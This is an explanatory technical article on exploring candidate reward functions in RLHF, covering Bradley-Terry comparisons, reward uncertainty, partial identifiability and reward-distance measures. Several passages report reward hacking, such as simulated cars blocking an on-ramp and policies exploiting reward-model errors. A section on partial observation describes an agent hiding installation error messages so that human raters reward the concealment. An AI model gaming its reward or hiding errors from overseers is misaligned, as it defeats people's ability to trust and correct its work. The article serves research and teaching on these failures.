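# Exploring candidate reward functions in learning from human feedback

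## Reward functions, human comparisons and exploration

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns what people want from their judgments of its behavior. Most often, people choose the better of two examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts instead from a reward function, a rule that assigns each state, action or response a number for how good it is. An engineer writes that rule by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. People can recognize a well-scrambled egg, but it is hard to define one with a formula over a robot's sensor readings.

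RLHF estimates the reward function from feedback, and the estimate is uncertain because many different reward functions usually fit the same answers. A candidate reward function is one that the feedback so far has not ruled out. Reward exploration means gathering feedback, or choosing behavior, in order to learn which candidate is right. State exploration, which is older and better known, means trying unfamiliar situations and actions to learn what happens.

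### A thermostat that learns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that must learn to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A policy can also be random, giving a probability for each action. The thermostat influences the next temperature, but the physics of the room determines how fast the air warms or cools.

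A trajectory is the record of states and actions in order. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Temperatures of 65, 67, 69, 71 and 70 earn rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The return is 3 without discounting and about 2.2 with γ = 0.9. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random, and over many attempts it settles on heating when the room is cold.

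The same terms apply, imperfectly, to language models. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the policy is the model. A trajectory is then usually one step long, and the reward is a single number for the whole response.

### Exploring when the reward is visible

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward each time it acts and learns nothing about the rewards of the actions it did not take. So it must choose between taking the best action it knows and trying one it knows less about.

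Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe a case equivalent to a gambler choosing among three levers that each either pay or don't. The gambler has won 600 of 1,000 pulls on the first lever, 400 of 1,000 on the second, and two of five on the third. A greedy gambler, who always takes the highest estimate, pulls the first lever forever. That is probably right, but five pulls are too few to judge the third lever, which could easily be the best. The second lever, after 1,000 pulls, has almost no chance of being the best. One common remedy is to pull a lever at random now and then, which tests the third lever but spends just as many of these random pulls on the second.

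Better remedies direct exploration toward particular states and actions. One is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for states and actions the agent has rarely tried. The bonus is typically proportional to one over the square root of the number of tries. By that formula, the third lever's bonus would be about 14 times the first lever's.

Optimism means acting on the most favorable reward estimate that the data still allow. The standard version is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, trace to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985. It adds a margin of error to each lever's average and pulls the lever with the highest total. The gambler gains if that lever is good, and if it is bad, further pulls shrink its margin until the gambler moves on. Chen and colleagues prove that the average shortfall per pull,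 compared with always pulling the best lever, approaches zero as the number of pulls grows. The margin acts as a novelty bonus whose size depends on how wrong the average could plausibly be.

Thompson sampling, introduced in 1933 for a problem in clinical trials, explores through random draws instead of a margin. The gambler keeps a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the levers' possible payout rates given the results so far. The gambler draws one payout rate per lever from it, pulls the lever with the highest draw, and updates the posterior after each result. In the three-lever case, this picks the levers with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities that each lever is the best. Thompson sampling is closely related to optimism mathematically. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) shows how to convert performance guarantees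 for UCB algorithms into guarantees for Thompson sampling that hold on average over the starting beliefs.

All of this relies on the agent receiving a reward when it acts. For most of their treatment of larger problems, Chen and colleagues go further and give the learner the whole reward function in advance, so it only has to learn how the environment works. When learning from human feedback, the agent must also learn the reward function, and it can't do that just by visiting new states.

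### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The method of Christiano and colleagues is a loop. The agent acts under its current policy while a program records it. The program cuts pairs of clips from the recordings, each clip one to two seconds long, and shows each pair to a person. The person marks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. The program then fits a neural network, the reward model, to all the answers so far to estimate the reward function the person has in mind. The policy trains on the reward model's outputs as though they were rewards from the environment. This changes the agent's behavior, which produces new clips to compare. All these steps run at the same time, so the agent never has to wait for a person.

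The main advantage of this approach is that it needs little human effort. Hired raters took three to five seconds per comparison, and people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons, and on one of them, Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback. With 900 comparisons, a simulated hopping robot learned in under an hour to do backflips, a behavior for which no reward function was available.

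Collecting comparisons repeatedly during training also matters. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally endlessly. As its policy changed, the agent began to behave in ways that the early comparisons did not cover.

To turn answers into numbers, the method needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference in reward. For options A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B):

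P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

For a clip, r is the sum of the rewards over its length. If two clips have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A difference of 1 raises the probability for the clip with the higher reward to about 0.73, a difference of 2 to about 0.88, and a difference of 3 to about 0.95. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them.

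The formula implies that people almost never err when the gap is large, but anyone comparing hundreds of clips will sometimes make mistakes even then. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and, more usefully, caps predictions at 0.95.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that people often judge a behavior by how far it falls short of the alternatives, taking future outcomes into account, and that immediate reward is the wrong quantity to fit. Their method, based on this idea, consistently improved results on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and human preference datasets. Better training results are only indirect evidence about how people judge, though, and Bradley-Terry remains the usual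 starting point.

### Keeping several candidates in play

Fitting a reward model in this way produces one reward function. With Bayes' rule, we can instead keep several candidates and track how probable each one is. In the earlier thermostat example, if the household has never said what it wants, three candidates seem possible: warmth at all times, low fuel use at all times, or warmth when somebody is home and low fuel use otherwise.

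The first question compares two evenings when the family was home, one with the heater keeping the room at 70°F and one with the heater off. Suppose the first and third candidates, which both value warmth on such an evening, score the heated evening 2 points higher than the unheated one, while the second, the low-fuel candidate, scores it 1 point lower. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the family prefers the heated evening is then 0.88 under the first and third candidates and 0.27 under the second. If the family does prefer it, we apply Bayes' rule by multiplying each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer under that candidate, then rescaling so that the total is 1.

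| Candidate reward function | At the start | Heated evening preferred | Same answer again | Unheated empty house preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth at all times | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Low fuel use at all times | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Warmth when somebody is home | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The last column comes from a new question comparing two days when the house was empty. The heated day scores 2 points higher than the other day under warmth at all times, and 1 point lower under the other two candidates. This question largely separated the two warmth candidates, which would have stayed level after any number of questions about evenings at home.

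The doubt about which row is right is epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove. The randomness in people's answers would remain. Even if the household's reward function were known, a difference of 1 would still produce the "wrong" answer 27% of the time, however many questions had already been asked.

A 50% forecast can reflect either kind of uncertainty. If every candidate reward function rates two clips as equal, the person's answer is random and gives no information about which candidate is right. If half of the candidates (by probability) give one clip a 95% chance of winning and the other half give it 5%, the average is still 50%, but one answer nearly settles which half is right. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe the goal of choosing questions as quickly reducing epistemic uncertainty, the kind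 that comes from not knowing which candidate is right. Neural networks allow too many possible reward functions to list, so many methods train an ensemble of several reward models on the same feedback and use their disagreement to estimate uncertainty.

### From preference learning to language models

Learning behavior from human judgments is older than the name RLHF. In TAMER, an early system, people scored an agent's actions one by one. Kaufmann and colleagues date the modern form to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011 and which replaced numerical scores with comparisons. Some of the early systems handled only small problems, with features that researchers coded by hand. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep neural networks and tasks with dozens of moving parts.

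Later work applied human feedback to language models. Lambert singles out a 2019 paper on fine-tuning them from human preferences, and then InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, whose three-stage recipe became standard. Its developers first trained the model to answer questions by imitating examples. They then fitted a reward model to people's choices between responses, using about 33,000 prompts, and finally trained the language model against that reward model on about 31,000 prompts. ChatGPT used the same methods with small changes in data collection.

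In the last stage, training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the reference policy, which is the language model before this stage. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy, and optimizing a policy too hard against it leads the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Human feedback is now one source of reward among several. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the current training sequence as pretraining on text, training on example answers, preference tuning, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the mathematics is right or the code passes its tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes another source, in which a language model grades a response against a rubric of explicit criteria. Even where an automatic check exists, developers still have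 to decide how much style or length should count. As Kim and colleagues point out, many realistic language tasks have no reliable checker, which pushes developers back towards human feedback.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a loop similar to the one from 2017. It pauses training at intervals to collect written comments from an expert, updates the reward model with them, and then resumes training. In the experiments, a strong language model played the expert. Reward models trained only on the expert's numerical scores were much less robust, so the form of the feedback matters as well as the amount.

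The standard procedure fits one reward model to the data and trains the policy on it, without keeping a list of candidates. Chen and colleagues call this failure to account for reward uncertainty a major caveat. In the household above, after two evenings at home, such a procedure would have chosen one of two equally supported reward functions without asking the household, and so decided whether to heat an empty house.

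## Why visiting new states does not reveal what people want

The gambler in the earlier example can correct a bad estimate of the third lever by pulling it, because each pull reveals a reward. In learning from human feedback, as Kaufmann and colleagues describe it, the agent has no access to a reward function, so an action reveals only the state that follows. A robot's camera can record that the robot crossed a lawn, how long it took and whether the wheels slipped, but it can't record whether the owner minded.

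Visiting new states improves the learner's predictions of where its actions lead, but it usually gives no evidence about what people want, which is why reward exploration is needed. Without new answers from a person, every candidate reward function that fitted the earlier answers still fits them. For example, the wheels slip on wet grass whichever reward function the owner has in mind. Each candidate therefore gives that observation the same probability, and updating by Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. A person's answer can change them, as the household's answers did in the thermostat example. Places that people have already arranged to suit themselves are an exception. A fence around the lawn, for instance, is some evidence about what the owner wants.

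### Three routes and three candidates

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a house by the lawn (L), the path (P) or the road (D), and three candidate reward functions are equally likely.

| Candidate | Lawn (L) | Path (P) | Road (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| R2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| R3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The robot drives every route several times. It learns that the lawn is bumpy and that the road takes four minutes, but each candidate reward function still has a probability of 1/3. The best route is the lawn under R1, the path under R2 and the road under R3. Without asking, the robot should take the path, which has an average reward of 1.67 across the candidates, compared with 1.33 for the road and 1 for the lawn.

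Uncertainty is measured in bits, and three equally likely candidates amount to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Suppose the owner always names the route with the higher reward. Asked "Lawn or path?", the owner says "lawn" under R1 and "path" under R2 and R3, so the probabilities of the two answers are 1/3 and 2/3. The expected information is:

−(1/3)·log₂(1/3) − (2/3)·log₂(2/3) = 0.918 bits

If the answer is "lawn", R1 is right and the robot can stop asking. If it is "path", R2 and R3 remain, and asking "Path or road?" provides one more bit by settling which is right. The robot needs this second question two times out of three, so it learns an average of 0.918 + 2/3 = 1.585 bits in total, which equals its initial uncertainty about which reward function is right.

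After the owner answers "path" to the first question, the robot would learn nothing by asking "Lawn or road?", because R2 and R3 both rate the road higher. If the owner's answers are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the first question gives only about 0.22 bits of information, so the robot has to ask more questions.

The noiseless answers raise the robot's expected reward per delivery from 1.67 to 2 after the first question, and to 2.33 once it has asked the second where needed. Answering may not be worth the owner's time for a single delivery, but it almost certainly is if the robot makes a delivery every day.

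| | State exploration | Reward exploration |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | What each action leads to | How good people think the result is |
| What reveals it | Taking the action and observing | A person's answer |
| What it costs | Running time, wear, accidents | People's time and attention |
| When it can stop | When more visits would not change the plan | When all plausible candidates recommend the same behavior |
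| What failure looks like | The robot never finds a good route | The robot reliably takes a route that people dislike |

Reward exploration can stop while several candidates remain if the same route is best under all of them. For example, if a fourth candidate, R4, gave the three routes values of 10, 2 and 1, the robot should take the lawn under both R1 and R4, so it would not need to know which was right.

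The two kinds of exploration also depend on each other. People can compare only the drives that the robot can show them, unless the method can invent behavior to ask about, such as a drive into a hidden trap. So the robot usually visits some states before asking people to compare drives, and some methods explore states thoroughly first.

### How a wrong reward model stays wrong

In the example, the robot drove everywhere. In practice, the policy trains on the current reward model, so it goes where that model predicts high rewards. The next comparisons come from those places.

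Suppose R1 is right but the current reward model matches R2. The robot takes the path and, through random variation, sometimes the road. The owner prefers the path to the road, as both R1 and R2 predict. A thousand such answers would leave R1 and R2 equally probable. The owner would like the lawn best, but never compares it with anything.

If the reward model instead overrates the lawn, the robot drives across it, and the owner has a chance to object. But the owner can do so only if the comparison includes something better. If both clips show the robot on the lawn, the owner can't express a preference for the path.

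Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, studied this problem using hand-written reward functions with known faults. Their four simulated tasks were highway traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and watering tomatoes in a small grid. In the traffic task, the faulty reward function rewarded average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block an on-ramp so that other vehicles couldn't merge. The researchers then tried to correct each reward function with comparisons, which a program answered using the true reward.

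One existing method compared pairs of behaviors from the current policy, choosing the pairs for which its predictions were least certain. It often failed to repair the reward function, even with many comparisons. The researchers' method, preference-based reward repair, compares the current policy's behavior with that of a second policy supplied in advance, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. By the end of training, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. A randomly initialized second policy worked about as well, which suggests that the improvement came from the contrast between the two behaviors. The new method also used a different training objective, but when the older methods were given that objective, they matched it only in the traffic task.

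A related problem occurs in language models when researchers stop collecting comparisons too early. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model over four rounds, using a much larger reward model in place of the human judge. They collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round. When they used only comparisons from the starting model, the policy's true score eventually collapsed as its responses moved away from those the reward model had trained on. Adding new comparisons each round prevented the collapse, especially when the researchers also kept all the old ones. The gains faded after three rounds, and a small gap between the learned and true rewards remained after four. Restarting the policy from the starting model each round was safest, because a policy that had already exploited the reward model's errors often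 failed to recover.

According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), accuracy on other models' responses is a poor substitute for accuracy on the policy's own. In its experiments, reward models that judged other models' responses well but the policy's badly tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. Questions therefore need to cover both what the policy does now and the alternatives it has stopped trying.

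### Learned rewards that fail to train a new policy

If a method has learned what people want, its reward function should be able to train another policy from scratch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by freezing learned reward functions and training new, randomly initialized policies on them. The paper calls the original policy the sampler, because that policy produced the clips for comparison, and calls the new policies relearners.

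The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A program answered 2,000 comparisons by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the true reward. The researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners per run.

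Policies trained alongside the reward function improved when given up to eight times as much experience with no extra questions to people, but new policies trained on the resulting reward function did worse. Clips from an 8-million-step run showed mostly good running, while those from a 1-million-step run covered a wider range. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the longer runs left the reward model with too little data on the transition from bad to good running, which a new policy has to go through. They did not test this explanation directly. The experiment shows that more experience can't be relied on to replace people's answers, but the extra experience came from a policy pursuing reward, so we can't conclude that deliberately seeking new states does harm.

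Their second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner half. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the reward model had little data about the outside and sometimes mistakenly gave it high rewards. With a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same either way, so testing them alone would have missed the problem.

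These were simple tasks with simple rewards, and even there the effect did not always appear. In a smaller grid, training the sampler for longer did not noticeably hurt the relearners.

Later tests have had mixed results. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found similar failures when they learned rewards from 100 demonstrations by a trained expert policy instead of from comparisons. New policies trained on the final reward earned a negative return on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and stopped improving short of the expert's level on three other robots. Results improved greatly when they used several reward models, kept the recordings of all earlier policies and occasionally reset the policy during reward learning. After a reset, the policy repeats mistakes from early training, which gives the reward model data on them.

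The rewards that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired worked better for training new policies, which were close to optimal in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. Training for longer than during the repair gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance on the insulin task eventually got worse.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 17 reward models to train copies of one language model, which initially averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Reward models that suited the training setup raised that average to around 60, and their own benchmark scores, from 49.8 to 68.5, made little difference. Reward models built from a different line of models or trained on different prompts did much worse, including some with top benchmark scores.

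Those benchmark scores did predict how well a reward model picked the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Unlike training, picking responses doesn't change what the language model writes, which may explain part of the difference.

A frozen reward can also work. In the mathematics training described in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen learned reward kept working while the policy changed, and training was as steady as with a supervised baseline. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that training on a frozen reward model was enough when the model already captured the true reward, but that otherwise the policy exploited the model's errors and performance collapsed. Neither experiment used human feedback, but both fit the view that success depends on whether the early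 data covered the behavior that training later produces.

### Reducing preference learning to ordinary reinforcement learning

There is a serious argument that learning from comparisons needs little new machinery. Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), proved that existing reinforcement learning algorithms can often learn from comparisons with no extra interaction with the environment. Their method puts an interface between the algorithm and the person. The algorithm explores as usual and requests a reward for each trajectory, and the interface supplies one as follows:

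1. It keeps the set of candidate reward functions that fit the answers so far, along with one fixed trajectory recorded at the start.
2. For each new trajectory, it checks how much the candidates disagree about the difference in reward between that trajectory and the fixed one.
3. If they nearly agree, it returns the difference without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, it has people compare the two trajectories many times, converts the share of wins into a reward difference, and discards the candidates that don't fit.

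The algorithm then needs no more interactions than it would if it could see the rewards. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most proportional to:

d² / (α²·g²)

Here d measures how complex the set of candidates is, α is the smallest slope of the formula that turns reward differences into choice probabilities, and g is the size of the reward errors the algorithm can tolerate. In a small problem with finitely many states and actions, d is roughly the number of state-action pairs. Doubling that number doubles the bound on interactions and quadruples the bound on questions.

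The proof requires the true reward function to be among the candidates, the algorithm to tolerate small errors in the reward, and the choice formula to be known and have a slope that stays above zero. Wang and colleagues prove that if the formula is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even when there are only two possible formulas. It can also be impossible to identify if people never make mistakes.

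Perfect answers can be a problem for the delivery robot because they reveal only the order of the routes, which is the same under R1 (3, 2, 1) and R4 (10, 2, 1). The order is enough if the robot can simply choose the lawn. But suppose the gate to the lawn is open only 40% of the time, and a robot that finds it shut has to take the road. Trying the lawn is then worth 0.4·3 + 0.6·1 = 1.8 under R1 and 0.4·10 + 0.6·1 = 4.6 under R4, while the path is worth 2 under both. The robot should therefore try the lawn under R4 but not under R1, and perfect answers about the three routes can't distinguish the two. With Bradley-Terry noise, the owner would choose the lawn over the path 73% of the time under R1 and almost always under R4, so the robot could use repeated answers to estimate how much more the lawn is worth than the path.

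The reduction counts questions and interactions separately, without accounting for how much effort one takes relative to the other, and the bound on questions can be very large. If two trajectories can differ in reward by 5, the Bradley-Terry slope α falls to about 0.0066, and the factor 1/α² exceeds 22,000. The bound is so large because people almost always choose a much better option, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

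The method also assumes that repeated answers about one pair are independent, but someone who remembers the first answer will probably repeat it. Wang and colleagues have a similar doubt about a variant in which one person ranks many copies of the same two items. Finding the largest disagreement among all the candidates is also difficult. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to get such precise measures of uncertainty outside small problems.

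Some preferences don't fit any reward function, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For such preferences, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, and reduce the search to a two-player game.

Wang and colleagues' result is compatible with the case for reward exploration, since their interface issues queries exactly when the candidate reward functions disagree. The result shows that a separate component can handle reward exploration while an ordinary algorithm explores the states. They also argue against learning the entire reward function first because, unless good data already exist, gathering enough varied behavior to ask about would be at least as hard as the original reinforcement learning problem.

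### When passive data collection is enough

The robot does not always need to choose its questions carefully. If the delivery company already has a log in which the owner compared all three routes, the robot can learn the owner's ranking from that.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, works out when this holds for language models. The comparisons come from a fixed log of responses that the reference policy wrote. Kang measures the reward lost by choosing the response that the learned reward function ranks highest, and proves that the expected loss shrinks exponentially as comparisons accumulate. Reaching a loss of 0.0001 takes roughly twice as many comparisons as reaching 0.01. Earlier guarantees, which measured how well the learner recovered the best policy's full set of response probabilities, implied that it would take about 100 times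 as many.

The proof assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the best response to each prompt beats every alternative by a clear margin. Once the errors in the learned rewards are small compared with that margin, the top-ranked response is the best one, and estimating the rewards more precisely doesn't change the choice.

The reference policy must also be able to produce the best response, and in practice it must do so often enough for that response to appear in the log. If it writes the best response to a prompt once in a million attempts, a log of 10,000 comparisons for that prompt has only about a 2% chance of containing it. The guarantee would still hold, but only with a far larger log.

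The penalty for moving away from the reference policy can also make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner with this penalty can train on its best current estimate, without optimism, and its total shortfall will still grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In each round, their method compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy.

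It works because the penalty keeps the best policy close to the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy makes any response at most exp(η) times as likely as the reference policy does, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. At η = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so the reference policy already produces every response that the best policy would produce often. At η = 10 the factor is about 22,000, and the bound on the shortfall grows as the factor does. The best policy may then often produce responses that the reference policy almost never produces, and ordinary sampling could take a very long time to find them.

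## Which reward functions remain possible after feedback

Even if people compared every possible pair of behaviors any number of times, several reward functions could still predict the same answers. Researchers call this partial identifiability. It does harm only if the remaining reward functions lead to different behavior.

### How answers cut down the candidates

The feasible set contains every reward function that is consistent with the feedback so far. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn each piece of feedback into a condition that the reward function has to meet. If a person says that trajectory B is at least as good as trajectory A, the condition is:

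return of A ≤ return of B

This is a hard comparison, meaning the learner treats the answer as certain and discards every reward function that gives A the higher return. After several answers, the feasible set contains only the reward functions that are consistent with all of them, so new answers can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

Suppose the delivery robot's only information is that the lawn, the path and the road each have a value between 0 and 1. With one axis per route, the possible reward functions fill a cube. The answer "the path is at least as good as the lawn" removes half of the cube. A full ranking leaves a sixth of the cube, since there are six possible orders, and further comparisons of this kind between the routes remove nothing more. Answer frequencies can narrow the possibilities further. If the owner picks the path over the lawn 62% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula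 implies that the path is worth about 0.5 more than the lawn, which leaves only a thin slice of the cube.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) applies the same geometry to language models. The reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Each preference rules out some of the possible weights, and extra conditions from failure cases rule out more.

Some useless reward functions survive every hard comparison. For example, one that gives all behaviors the same value satisfies "at least as good" whatever people answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the same problem in learning from demonstrations, where a constant reward makes every behavior optimal, including the demonstrated one. One of its remedies is to penalize reward functions for making an action look optimal if no demonstrator took it. A mistaken answer can cause the opposite problem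 by removing the true reward function and leaving only wrong candidates. Methods that propose new candidates are useful in that situation.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the ambiguity about the reward function that remains after feedback with the ambiguity that is acceptable for the intended use. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward function consistent with the feedback gives the same result for that use.

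Adding a constant to every return is harmless because it doesn't change the choice between policies. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is usually harmless too, but the scale matters in language-model training, where doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

A less obvious harmless change is potential shaping. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

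new reward = old reward + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 1, the garden gate has a potential of 5, and everywhere else has a potential of 0. The robot then gains 5 on reaching the gate and loses 5 on leaving it. These individual rewards change, but every completed delivery has the same return as before.

Adding a constant to every step's reward is more dangerous than adding one to every return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, consider an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If we add 2 to each step's reward, the agent earns 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish the two reward functions, because both clips gain the same amount. This problem arises only in tasks whose length can vary, and Knox and colleagues report that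 it badly damaged their own experiments until they corrected for it.

Other errors stay hidden until the environment changes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B and B to C, while the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favorite.

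Skalse and colleagues prove that an expert's past choices of actions put essentially no limit on an action's value in a new environment where the probabilities of its outcomes have changed. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and the expert's choices reveal only that its average reward is 2. The outcomes could be worth 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 102 and −98. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely in a new environment, the action is worth 3.6, 0.4 or 82, respectively. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome as well as the action, and comparing the two outcomes directly could remove the ambiguity.

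### What unlimited comparisons can settle

Noisy answers can reveal how much rewards differ, not only which is larger. Skalse and colleagues show that a learner with unlimited answers about every pair of complete trajectories can recover all the returns up to one shared constant, which is enough to find the best policy. If people also compare fragments of different lengths, including single steps against empty fragments, the answers determine the reward of every step that can occur.

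These results require a large amount of data, people who see everything relevant, and an exact model of how those people's error rate depends on the difference in reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons can't determine the scale of the rewards when a model also has to learn how uncertain each response's quality is, because doubling all the rewards and uncertainties leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The paper proposes adding two fixed quality thresholds. The probabilities that a response exceeds each threshold together determine its average quality and its uncertainty.

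Perfect answers reveal less than noisy ones, as with the delivery robot and the gate that was open 40% of the time. Knox and colleagues give a simple proof in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky action has equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. If the win is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If the win is 9, it is worth −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, a person who compares outcomes without error ranks winning first, safety second and losing last, so no number of these answers shows which action to take.

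Even when nothing is random, perfect answers to comparisons can fail to show which behavior is best. Suppose quitting a task loses 10 points, while finishing it takes two steps that lose either 4 or 6 points each. Finishing is better if each step loses 4 points, and quitting is better if each loses 6. But a single step loses fewer points than quitting in both cases, so comparing single steps with quitting gives the same answers.

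Like Kim and colleagues, Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the decisions fall short of the best ones available. They prove that judgments based on regret determine the best policies even without noise. Their regret model also predicted real people's choices better than the usual model in a grid-based delivery task. But the model assumes that people recognize good decisions and ignore luck. In the gambling example, someone who thinks the gamble is worthwhile would have to prefer taking it and losing 10 points to playing safe. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on training and how the question is asked.

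### When people see only part of what happened

The guarantee for noisy answers fails if people can't see everything that matters. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an AI agent installs software, and a person judges it from a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used that command, so the person's answers depend only on an average over the two possibilities.

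Suppose success is worth 10 without the command and 4 with it, and the person considers the two cases equally likely. The average is 7. Values of 0 without the command and 14 with it have the same average, so they lead to the same answers to every question, but they make hiding errors the best policy. In general, Lang and colleagues show that the answers leave open any change to the returns that averages to zero under the person's beliefs for every possible observation, provided that some reward function could produce the changed returns. Unlike potential shaping, such a change can alter the best policy.

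In a second example, about whether an agent should print a long installation report, the person's answers determine the returns up to a constant despite partial observation, if the learner knows the person's beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested four versions of the two examples using simulated people. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the person's beliefs found it in three. One of those three successes was luck, because harmful ambiguity remained. In practice, the learner would also have to estimate what people believe about the things they can't see.

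### Measuring the distance between reward functions

We need a measure of distance that shows whether two candidates differ in a way that matters. Comparing neural network parameters is misleading because two networks with very different parameters can give identical rewards. Comparing the rewards directly is also misleading because harmless changes, such as scaling, can make two candidates look far apart.

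EPIC, the method of Gleave and colleagues, first removes the effects of potential shaping and then measures how closely the two sets of rewards move together. If ρ is their correlation, the distance is:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

It runs from 0 for rewards that rise and fall in proportion to 1 for exact opposites. For a single choice among three routes, only this last formula matters. The table compares other reward functions with R1, the robot's candidate that values the lawn at 3, the path at 2 and the road at 1.

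| Reward function (lawn, path, road) | Ordinary distance from R1 | Correlation-based distance from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times R1 (30, 20, 10) | 33.7 | 0 |
| R4 (10, 2, 1) | 7.0 | 0.21 |
| R2 (0, 2, 1) | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| R3 (0, 1, 2) | 3.3 | 1 |

R2 is the closest to R1 by ordinary distance, although it rates the lawn worst instead of best. R4 is much closer by the correlation-based distance, because it ranks the routes in the same order as R1.

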